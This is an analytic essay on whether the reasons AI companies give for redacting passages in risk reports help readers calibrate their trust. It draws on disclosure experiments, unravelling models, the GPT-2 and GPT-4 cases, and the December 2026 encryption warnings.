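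Feedback on a system's accuracy gives people a better basis for trust than an explanation does. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested programs of differing accuracy, including one that was right only 3% of the time. People could see that program fail, and they did not trust it, whatever explanation came with it. Readers of a report on catastrophic risk get almost no such feedback, because a company can be badly wrong about a rare disaster for years before anything happens.

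### Mixed motives at OpenAI

The release of GPT-2 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows that even a substantive reason for withholding something can be hard to interpret. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, saying it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

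The low level of misuse by November doesn't settle the dispute, because it is consistent with three explanations. The danger may have been real and the delay gave people time to prepare, or OpenAI may have sincerely overestimated it. The company may also have exaggerated the danger to attract attention, since some people take secrecy as a sign that the hidden thing must be powerful. The eventual release does count against the suspicion that OpenAI was protecting a commercial asset, because the company gave the model away. It also let outsiders examine the model, whereas readers of a redacted passage seldom get to see what was withheld.

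In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used in training, and how the company had assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

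Nobody could have learned that from the report, because it did not say which reason applied to which omission, or how much each reason mattered. This also made the explanation hard to refute. Even if a critic had proved that publishing the model's size would endanger nobody, the explanation could still have been true, because rivals might have profited from the information. OpenAI could have given a separate reason for each omission, and critics could then have disputed each one.

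Still, citing both competition and safety was more informative than citing safety alone. A company that wanted only to look responsible would have left competition out, so readers had some reason to believe it was a factor.

### What exposing a false reason requires

Defenders of explanations reply that the risk of exposure keeps companies honest. For that threat to work, someone independent of the company has to learn what it withheld. This might be a former employee, a court, a regulator who can demand the full text, or an outside reviewer. That person must also be free to speak, which a confidentiality agreement or a government secrecy rule may prevent. Customers, investors or officials then have to believe the disclosure and care enough to penalize the company.

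Even a full leak may not show that a vague label was false. Suppose a company removes four pages and labels them "public safety", but only one paragraph contains a dangerous instruction and the rest describes an embarrassing failure. A leak would show that the company cut too much, but the company could still defend the label as true.

The experiments cannot show how well this threat works, because no participant learned months later that an explanation had been false, and no company risked losing customers over it.

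Exposure also doesn't help when the reason for secrecy is true but the withheld information includes bad news. In the toxin example, a leak from the company whose model succeeded would confirm that the missing details were dangerous. Detecting the unsound conclusion requires comparing it with the hidden results, not just verifying the footnote.

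## The view that openness can lower trust that is deserved

Some writers worry that an honest organisation can lose trust it deserves by telling the public more about itself, whereas a company that gives an empty reason may gain trust it has not earned. If they are right, a company with a sound risk report could lose trust by describing what it removed, and its readers could judge it less accurately than if they had been told less.

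### Three meanings of "transparency paradox"

Writers often call this problem the "transparency paradox", a name they also use for two other problems. Andrew Burt, a lawyer who works on AI, used it in a 2019 article to mean that the more a company reveals about how an AI system works, the easier the system is to attack. Ethan Bernstein, who studies organisations, used it in 2012 to describe a mobile phone factory in China where workers hid their own faster methods when managers could watch them, and produced more behind a curtain.

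*Lying increases trust in science* (Hyde, 2025) describes the paradox that trust in science requires transparency, but transparency about science, medicine and government reduces trust.

Only the third problem is directly about whether openness brings trust closer to what an organisation deserves. Burt's problem can justify a redaction no matter how much readers trust the company, and Bernstein's is about how people behave when others watch them.

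### An audience with the wrong picture

The philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, honest or sincere with the public. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that John thinks non-experts who accept a scientific claim rely on two premises. The first is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists making a claim is that it meets scientific standards. The second is that people should believe claims that meet those standards. People who reject climate science usually accept the standards but suspect that political or financial motives have corrupted the institutions.

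Openness lets people see how institutions work, but John argues that many people misjudge what they see because they have a false picture of good science. For instance, they may think that scientists should never be dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until researchers can gather enough evidence.

John's main example is the 2009 release of emails between climate scientists after someone hacked the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one email, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Some members of the public took this as proof of a cover-up, but closer inspection showed nothing like corruption or fraud, as Moore notes in a reply to John, *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018).

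The climate findings therefore lost trust that they deserved. It is less clear whether the scientists deserved to lose trust, because one of them wrote about having found "a way around" freedom-of-information requests. A reader could reasonably trust the temperature record as much as before but have less faith in the unit's willingness to answer critics. The case is also weak evidence about voluntary openness, because a hacker chose the timing and the emails came without context.

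John concludes that experts may sometimes "well-lead" the public, which means guiding people to a true belief by leaving out complications or giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports. Moore points out that economists already do something similar. According to the economist Dani Rodrik, they disagree in seminars about the effects of trade agreements but keep their doubts out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

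Even when well-leading works, it doesn't produce calibrated trust. People accept a conclusion that is probably right, but with more confidence than the evidence supports, and they might have accepted a wrong conclusion from the same experts just as readily. Moore adds that experts can't admit to well-leading without defeating its purpose, and that it only works on people who already trust them. It therefore suits AI companies poorly, because about three-quarters of American adults in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Figdor argues that openness and honesty matter most for institutions that can't count on public deference.

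John's argument is strongest when the institution is known to be sound, as climate science is. Readers of a risk report are still trying to find out whether the company is sound. Silence would protect their trust equally well whether or not the company deserved it.

Moore also thinks John overlooks that people rarely judge experts alone. Instead, they rely on journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups to scrutinize experts for them. AIDS activists, for example, learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, which may have led to better science. If such intermediaries can put a disclosure in context, the public's false picture of science does less damage.

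### When explaining changes the work

John worries that openness makes good experts look bad, while Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, is concerned that it makes them worse at their work and so less deserving of trust. Nguyen develops an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in 2002 that people may massage the truth when they know everything they write will become public.

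Nguyen's argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts often can't assess the real reasons. Some take years of training to follow, and others rest on practised judgement, such as a paediatrician's ability to see at a glance that a baby is ill.
3. Experts therefore feel pressure to give reasons that outsiders can understand.
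4. That pressure distorts what experts say and do.

In the mildest case, experts act as they would have anyway and invent an acceptable reason afterwards. Stricter oversight can make them avoid any action they can't justify publicly. At worst, they adopt the public justification as their own goal.

For example, the website Charity Navigator long rated charities largely on how little they spent on administration. Donors could easily understand that measure, but it led charities to employ too few people to do their work well. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would get worse.

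Trust can rise even as an organization becomes less capable. For example, a donor may trust a declining charity more after seeing that it spends little on administration.

Requiring reasons could distort AI risk reports in a similar way. A company that must justify every redaction will be tempted to write "public safety" even when it also wants to avoid embarrassment. It might also favour tests that produce a simple score over a specialist's hard-to-explain suspicion that the model is behaving oddly.

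Nguyen still thinks experts should face scrutiny, which is most justified when they are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned. An AI company has a financial interest in a reassuring report, which is a strong reason for scrutiny. But the general public has little time and mostly lacks the expertise, so Nguyen's argument supports scrutiny by specialists over a demand that companies justify everything to everyone.

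### Honesty about bad news

Hyde explains the paradox by arguing that the effect of openness depends on what people learn from it. Good news about science raises trust, while bad news, such as a failed experiment or a conflict of interest, lowers it. In *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science* (2025), Hyde gives the example of American doctors, who lost some public trust after a change in the law exposed their links to drug companies. Many people think doctors should never have such links, so they were disappointed to learn that some do.

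This seems to imply that scientists should report only good news and lie when there isn't any. Hyde rejects that as a "fake solution" because most people think such lies are wrong and the truth usually comes out. Hyde instead proposes teaching people how science works, including that scientists have biases and that science looks for the best explanation of the evidence rather than certain proof. Bangor University's *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds* quotes Hyde as saying that people with overly high expectations distrust science that is "imperfect but still trustworthy".

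A fall in trust after bad news is not paradoxical, because calibrated trust should fall when people learn something that counts against an organisation. Patients who learned that a drug company was paying for their doctor's travel may have been right to trust the doctor less. Hyde's argument applies when trust falls further than the news warrants.

A reader can reason sensibly and still lose too much trust in a careful company that admits a failure, if they underestimate how often careful companies find faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 careful AI companies and 100 careless ones, that testing reveals a failed safeguard at 80 of the careful companies and 90 of the careless ones, and that all 170 admit it. A reader who learns that a company has had such a failure should think there is a 47% chance that it is careful (80 out of 170), barely lower than the 50% before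 the admission. But a reader who believes that only five of the careful companies would have a failure puts the chance at about 5% (5 out of 95).

Telling the reader the true figure would correct the mistake and could even reverse the effect of the news. If careless companies hardly test their models and only 40 of them find a failure, the chance that a company admitting a failure is careful rises to 67% (80 out of 120).

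Hyde's remedy is plausible, but Hyde claims only that it could help. It would also be harder to apply to AI companies than to science, because people agree less about how many faults a careful company should find. Experiments in which researchers tell people about a vaccine's drawbacks or the uncertainty of a figure test more directly whether this kind of honesty lowers trust.

### Students who expected a better grade

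Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested whether the effect of an explanation depends on disappointed expectations. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays. A program then adjusted each grade to allow for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the students to one of three levels of explanation:

- Low: the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from the student's peers.
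- Medium: the grade, with a paragraph explaining that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- High: the same paragraph, along with the individual grades and how the program had adjusted them.

Students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. The table gives students' average trust in the grading system, on a scale from 0 to 6.

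| Explanation | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system less than other students did at the low and high levels of explanation, but not at the medium level. Averaged across all students, the level of explanation had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.42). Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused disappointed students or drew their attention back to the low grade.

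The study doesn't show whether the disappointed students who saw the most detail were wrong to trust the system less. Everyone's grade came from the same procedure, so the differences in trust reflected what students read, not the system's quality. Earlier research had found that such adjustments make peer grades more accurate, which suggests the procedure deserved some trust. But Kizilcec did not check each grade against an expert's, and a student who saw one very low mark among several high ones may have had a fair complaint. The medium explanation could also have led students to trust the system too readily, because it mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm", which few of them could have evaluated.

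The results are also tentative. Each version had 30 to 39 readers, and Kizilcec compared disappointed students with the others at each level but did not directly test the fall from 3.72 to 2.77. One of the four questions behind the trust score was about how well students understood the grading, so part of that fall may reflect confusion rather than distrust.

The study is still relevant to redactions because readers who hoped for a full report may also feel let down. A short account of the company's rule for removing passages might reassure them, while more detail about particular passages might not. But that detail may be the only part that helps them judge whether the report is sound. A company that chose its explanations to maximise trust could therefore leave out the most useful information.

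### The cost of admitting AI use

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments on what happens when people admit that they used AI in their work. In every one, those who admitted it received less trust than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the University of Arizona, where both researchers work, says that more than 5,000 people took part and gives three examples of the penalty:

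| Who admitted using AI | Whose trust fell | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

The wording of the disclosure made little difference. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or required. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who viewed technology favourably.

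Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as less proper. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three judgements: whether the person is working in the usual way, whether they are committed to the job, and whether the work reflects their own judgement. An experiment with written scenarios supported this account.

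None of those judgements concerns the quality of the work. A professor who uses AI may grade more or less accurately than one who doesn't, and students can't tell which from the penalty. If the professor had promised to read every essay, students would be right to lose some trust in that promise. Their trust in the accuracy of the grades might have been too high before the admission or too low after it.

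Comparing true and false news gives better evidence of whether lost trust was deserved. *AI disclosure dilemma*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people. Labelling a story "AI-generated" reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The drop was an improvement for false stories, but it also took away trust that true stories deserved. If trust fell by about the same amount for both, the label did not help readers tell them apart.

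Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. That gives people a reason to admit it only if exposure is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admission lowers trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. A person who cares only about trust then does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Reimann and Schilke suggest that the loss of trust from admitting AI use may shrink as its use becomes normal. Admission would then be the better choice at lower risks of exposure.

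### How much detail news readers can take

Not every disclosure reduces trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In two later sessions, one group saw a one-line notice above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, assured readers of human review, and gave an address for reporting errors.

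| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Chose to see an article's source | 31% | 41% | 46% |
| Chose to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust, and the paragraph reduced it only for lifestyle articles. Subscriptions fell overall with the paragraph, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they preferred the detailed version. The disclosure readers ask for may therefore not be the one that leads them to trust an article.

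These results don't overturn Schilke and Reimann's. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small penalty for the one-line notice. Participants always read the articles without a disclosure first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences between those articles and the others. Comparing the notice with the paragraph avoids that problem, but the two differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, whereas the paragraph said AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to learning that AI had done more, not to the amount of detail. Results elsewhere are also mixed, and Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) note in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that disclosing AI use in advertising has had both positive and negative effects.

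Prajod and colleagues did not score the lifestyle articles for accuracy, and the news outlets were fictional, so there is no way to tell whether the articles deserved to lose trust. The increase in source-checking may be the more encouraging result, because checking a source can show a reader whether an article is sound. In interviews, however, people said they checked sources more out of interest in the topic than out of distrust. Readers of a redacted risk report also usually have no source to check.

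### From admitting AI use to admitting secrecy

The 16% to 20% penalties for admitting AI help can't be used to estimate how much a redaction would lower trust. Admitting AI help reveals something about how the work was done, which may be bad news in itself, whereas readers who are told that a report has gaps learn that there is something they don't know, which could be good or bad.

People who saw no disclosure in these experiments usually had nothing to make them suspicious, like readers of a report with an unmarked omission. The results are therefore more relevant to a company deciding whether to mark a gap than to one deciding whether to explain a gap that readers can already see. Readers who see a black bar may be suspicious before they read the reason for it. They are more like Kizilcec's disappointed students, whom a moderate explanation seems to have helped.

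The idea of legitimacy probably applies to AI too. Readers may accept that a company should withhold instructions for making a toxin but object if it withholds the results of a safety test. A stated reason could then restore trust by making the secrecy seem proper, whatever the results were.

The larger loss of trust after exposure may carry over as well, since people have an obvious reason to resent concealment whatever it concerns. A company that removes a passage silently risks that loss, while one that marks the gap loses less trust but loses it immediately. If exposure is unlikely, the silent company may keep more trust than the more honest one. Requiring every company to mark its redactions might not prevent the loss of trust from admitting to them, because Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when it was compulsory. But if regulators enforced the requirement,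 no company could avoid that loss by hiding the gap.

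## What a careful reader should infer from an explained omission

A company that silently removes a passage from a risk report can keep its readers' trust only if they draw no conclusion from missing evidence. Economists' models show what people should conclude when someone who could reveal a fact chooses not to, and how far a reason for withholding it should change that conclusion.

### When silence gives the secret away

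In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news does not work. Economists call this result unravelling.

Suppose five AI companies take the same safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best. Each company can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which.

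1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every company has the average score of 3. The companies that scored 4 and 5 look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. Customers now know that the silent companies scored 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. The company that scored 3 publishes.
3. The two companies left have an average of 1.5, so the one that scored 2 publishes.
4. Only one company is still silent, and everyone knows it scored 1.

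Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, list what this argument requires. The company must have the information and be unable to misreport it, and publishing must cost nothing. Everyone must agree on which results are better, know the range of possible results, and know that all these conditions hold. In their example, a student shows an employer three grades, A, A and B, and hides a fourth. If the conditions hold, the employer should assume that the fourth is an F. But if official transcripts are expensive, the student may simply be short of money.

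Risk reports break the condition about cost, because publishing the wrong passage could help someone make a weapon.

### When silence may be innocent

In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed what happens when silence can have an innocent cause. In his model, the audience is unsure whether the silent party has any information to give (Farina and Leccese, *Hiding a Flaw?*, 2025). The same logic applies if a company has the information but can't safely publish it.

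In a larger market where scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, suppose half of the companies can't publish, for reasons unrelated to their scores. Customers can no longer assume the worst about a silent company, and their best guess at its score settles at about 2.6. A company that scored 3 and is free to publish still does so, but one that scored 2 now does better by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from the companies that have no choice. The silent companies therefore include both high and low scorers. According to Farina and Leccese, two laboratory studies of games like this, from 1991 and 2003, found behaviour broadly in line with the theory.

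Innocent silence can look suspicious, as a long-running doubt about internet encryption shows. Much of that encryption uses mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and the US standards agency, NIST, published a widely used set of them in 2000. The curves came from starting numbers, or seeds, that engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, generated in the late 1990s. Years later nobody could remember exactly how the engineers had generated the seeds, and some people grew sceptical, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *A Good Day for Cryptography*.

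In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the current time. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the solution, rebuilt the procedure to check it. Valsorda (2026) adds in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody yet knows why. Still, the NSA seems to have stayed silent mainly because it had lost the explanation.

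### A model of one redacted passage

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a redaction should lower a reader's trust. In it, 1,000 companies each claim that their AI model is low-risk, and each has one passage of evidence about that claim. For 800 companies the passage is favourable, meaning it supports the claim. Readers know this proportion, so before they see any redactions they give each passage an 80% chance of being favourable.

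For a share of the companies, h, publishing the passage would be a real hazard, and they withhold it whatever it says. The other companies publish favourable evidence and withhold only bad news. The hazard is equally common among companies with favourable and unfavourable evidence. If h is 0.5, the companies divide like this:

| | Favourable evidence | Unfavourable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 400 withhold | 100 withhold |
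| No hazard | 400 publish | 100 withhold |

Readers see 600 redactions, 400 of which hide favourable evidence, so the chance that any one of them does is 67%. For other values of h, the chance is:

0.8h / (0.8h + 0.2)

The top line is the share of companies that withhold favourable evidence because of a hazard. The 0.2 is the share with unfavourable evidence, all of which withhold it whether or not there is a hazard.

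The chance is only 29% if h is 0.1, but 78% if h is 0.9. When real hazards almost never occur, the model comes close to unravelling and a gap almost always means bad news, but a gap is very weak evidence of bad news when nearly every passage of that kind is hazardous. Readers should therefore lose less trust in a company over a missing page on making a toxin than over a missing page on how many people work on safety.

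### What a stated reason adds

Now suppose companies can say why they withheld a passage. Every company with a real hazard says so. Among companies that are hiding bad news and have no such hazard, a share f bluff by claiming one anyway, and the rest give no reason. When a company claims a hazard, the chance that its evidence is favourable is:

0.8h / (h + 0.2(1 − h)f)

The denominator counts every company that claims a hazard, both the honest ones (h) and the bluffers. The table gives the result for three values of h. Its third row adds a checker who publicly exposes 80% of the bluffs, so readers stop believing those companies.

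| Who bluffs | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who could | 29% | 67% | 78% |
| Half | 42% | 73% | 79% |
| All, but a checker exposes 80% | 59% | 77% | 80% |
| Nobody | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If every company that could hide bad news behind a false reason does so, readers should believe the same thing they would have believed about an unexplained gap. Critics make this argument against footnotes such as "public safety". A reason becomes informative only when some companies with bad news decline to give it, or when someone catches those that give it falsely.

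Bluffing matters most where real hazards are rare. At h = 0.1, a claim that readers know to be honest raises their confidence from 29% to 80%, but a dishonest company also gains most by imitating such a claim there. At h = 0.9, readers can largely ignore the possibility of bluffing because few companies need to bluff.

The model also shows how well reasons help readers tell sound cases from unsound ones. If every company that could bluff does so, readers give each of the 600 passages withheld at h = 0.5 a 67% chance of being favourable, so discrimination is zero. If half of them bluff, readers give favourable passages 73% and unfavourable ones 55% on average, a difference of 18 points. The difference rises to 31 points with the checker and 40 if nobody bluffs. It grows because readers in the model know that any company withholding a passage without a credible reason is hiding bad news. In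 practice they should be less certain, since an honest company might fail to explain itself.

Readers' average confidence across the 600 passages stays at 67% in all four cases, because 400 of the passages are favourable whatever the companies say about them. Reasons only shift confidence towards passages with a credible explanation and away from the others. If printing reasons raised average trust in redacted passages, readers must have trusted them too little before or too much afterwards.

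### Why a true reason restores trust but goes no further

In this model, readers' confidence that a redacted passage is favourable never exceeds 80%, even if nobody bluffs and readers know it. A true reason is an innocent explanation for the gap, so readers stop treating the gap as a sign of bad news. But the reason doesn't reveal what the passage contains, so they return to what they believed before they saw the redaction. Of the 500 companies with a real hazard, and so a true reason to redact, 100 have unfavourable evidence.

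Trust can rise further only if we drop the model's assumption that having a true reason is unrelated to having good evidence. Suppose the withheld passages describe safeguards, and companies with effective safeguards have more details worth hiding from attackers. If 55% of companies with favourable evidence have a true reason to withhold details, but only 30% of those with unfavourable evidence do, a true reason raises the chance that the evidence is favourable to 88%.

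A real hazard can also be more common when the evidence is unfavourable. A test in which an AI model failed to help anyone make a toxin may produce little that is dangerous to print, whereas a test in which it succeeded produces instructions. If the hazard is real for 40% of companies with favourable evidence and 90% of those with unfavourable evidence, a true reason lowers the chance that the evidence is favourable to 64%. In both examples, half of all companies have a real hazard, so the results differ only because of how the hazard relates to the evidence. The second example seems closer to the truth for tests of dangerous abilities. A reader who learns that a passage about such a test really is too dangerous to publish should often become more worried about the model.

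A reason could also be evidence about the company that gives it. Suppose half of companies are careful and have favourable evidence 90% of the time, while the rest are careless and have it 70% of the time. If careful companies make up three-quarters of those that give a specific and true reason, readers should put the chance that such a company has favourable evidence at 85%. This is a version of the supporters' argument that giving reasons marks out the better companies. It depends on careful companies explaining themselves more often or more precisely than careless ones, which someone would have to establish from the companies' records.

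A company can also describe which way the withheld evidence points, or let an outside reviewer read it. Either gives readers information about the passage itself, so it could justify more than 80% if they have reason to believe what they are told.

### Silence in the laboratory

People are usually less suspicious of silence than these models imply they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a two-player game. A sender privately sees a number and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent, and a receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate.

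Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. Readers of a risk report seldom get such feedback.

A risk report covers many topics, and readers can see when a company publishes one result but withholds another. Farina and Leccese tested whether such selective disclosure makes people more suspicious. In one version of their game, the sender had a single number from 1 to 5, and in the other, the sender had two such numbers and could reveal both, one or neither.

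| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders revealed a 1 or a 2 | 16.5% | 33.4% |
| Senders revealed any number | 57.2% | 65% |
| Receivers' guess for a hidden number | close to 3 | close to 3 |

Senders with two numbers revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of hidden numbers. But receivers did not become more suspicious and kept guessing about 3, the average of all the numbers, although more than three-quarters of the hidden ones must have been 1s or 2s if each number came up equally often. Companies might therefore disclose more when a gap would stand out beside other results, even if readers don't notice it.

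Evidence from real markets also suggests that companies can often hide bad news without suffering its full consequences. Sah and Read cite a study of salad dressings, which found that nearly all low-fat brands stated their fat content, compared with 60% of medium-fat brands and 20% of high-fat brands. They also describe research on film studios, which found that when studios released weak films without showing them to critics first, early audiences were larger than they would have been after a bad review.

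### Doctors who hide a rating

In one of Sah and Read's six experiments on online doctor profiles, 493 people saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings and guessed the missing one. Their average guess was 77.0 out of 100 if the researchers had removed the rating at random and 75.9 if the doctor "did not provide" it. That difference was not statistically significant, so people treated a rating the doctor chose to leave out much the same as one removed at random. The average guess fell to 70.4 if the doctor had "refused to provide" the rating.

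Another experiment, with 1,104 people, tested when doctors benefit from hiding a rating of their trustworthiness. The ratings were between 51 and 99. Some people saw the doctor's rating, others saw one of four kinds of gap in its place, and all of them said how likely they were to choose the doctor. For each kind of gap, Sah and Read calculated a breakeven rating, below which a doctor attracts more patients by hiding the rating than by publishing it.

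| What patients saw | Breakeven rating |
|---|---|
| No sign that a rating was missing | 86.6 |
| A labelled blank space | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64.3 |

These resemble the first levels of openness about a redaction, from an unmarked omission to a clearly deliberate one. Fewer doctors gained by hiding their ratings when it was more obvious that they had chosen to. But even an open refusal helped doctors with the worst ratings. People put the likelihood of being chosen at 49% for a doctor who refused to publish a rating, compared with 35% for one who published a rating of 52. The exact ratings below which hiding helped are uncertain, because they are estimated from the answers of 126 people who each saw one of only three published ratings.

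Asking people to think about the doctor's motives helped only a little. In a third experiment, with 709 people, 86% explained the missing patient satisfaction rating by saying the doctor had deliberately left it out, and most of those suspected something negative. Only one person concluded that the doctor probably had the lowest rating, one star out of five. On average, people guessed about two and a half stars. They also thought the doctor would publish any rating above roughly three stars, so their guess made some sense.

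People were much more sceptical when they could compare doctors. In the fourth experiment, 117 students could move between the profiles of four doctors, one of whom had a strong financial conflict of interest and a trustworthiness rating of 50. Students who saw that this doctor had "declined to disclose" both facts were about as likely to choose the doctor as students who saw the facts themselves (48% and 45%). The figure was 67% for students who saw blank spaces. Sah and Read call this the maximum scepticism that game theory predicts, but students assuming the worst would have assumed a rating of 30, the lowest possible. Their reaction was closer to what the doctor's actual conflict and rating warranted, although with about 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a real difference between declining to disclose and disclosing.

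Assuming the worst would often be a mistake, because people hide middling results too. When 310 people played doctors writing their own profiles, 28% of those with a trustworthiness rating of 50 published it, as did 54% of those with 70 and 88% of those with 80. If the three ratings were equally common, the hidden ones would average about 60, compared with 67 for all ratings, so a careful reader should have marked down a missing rating by about 7 points rather than assumed it was 30. In a smaller experiment with 56 doctors and other health professionals, the pattern was similar, with 15% publishing a rating of 50 and 80% publishing a rating of 80.

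The participants' explanations suggest that a false reason for withholding information need not begin as a deliberate lie. Few mentioned what patients would infer from a gap, and most simply wanted to show good information and hide bad information. But a quarter of the 310 explained their decision about a conflict of interest by saying that the information was irrelevant, unreliable or ambiguous. Sah and Read often took this to be an excuse for hiding it. A company could similarly persuade itself that an embarrassing passage is also dangerous. However, 11 of the 19 people who disclosed a strong conflict of interest cited honesty or a similar duty, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who could bluff will.

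None of these doctors told patients why a rating was missing, so the experiments can't show how a stated reason changes readers' guesses. They do suggest that many readers start out too confident. In the model, a reader who ignores a redaction keeps 80% confidence when 67% or even 29% would be right. Marking the gap clearly could bring that confidence down towards the right level, and a footnote such as "public safety" could push it back up. Readers who distrust AI companies may start with much less confidence than people judging an imaginary doctor, and if their confidence is too low, a true reason could correct it.

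### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the affected methods, but said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

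Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

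Almost any official would withhold the details of a working attack on encryption that people still use, however many systems it affected, so h is close to 1 in the model. The missing details alone should therefore hardly change a reader's estimate of how widespread the danger is. Suspicion of the NSA should not change it much either, because bluffing makes little difference when h is high.

However, the hazard depends on what the discoveries are. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published other cryptography research on 30 November, which it said had no practical consequences for today's security systems. A harmless result is easier to publish, so the decision to withhold these methods is some evidence that the weaknesses matter. A reader who accepts the reason for secrecy should have less confidence in the affected encryption, even if the officials have been honest.

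Experts also tried to infer the secret from the NSA's advice. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but suggested that a larger version of another method, RSA, might serve as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. The removal list also has an innocent reading, because none of the methods on it are currently approved for those government systems. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not describe any of them as broken.

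Other people guessed at the missing information. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several conflicting accounts from well-known security specialists. Soghoian understood that people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. Many cryptographers already distrusted the NSA, which had secretly weakened security standards in the past, and Soghoian asks whether the agency had known of these flaws and kept them for its own use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

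The assurance that there was no immediate threat needs separate evidence, because it is a claim about the hidden discoveries rather than a reason for hiding them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, repeated the assurance and vouched that the discovery was new and valid. But the centre had learned of it from its US partner, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

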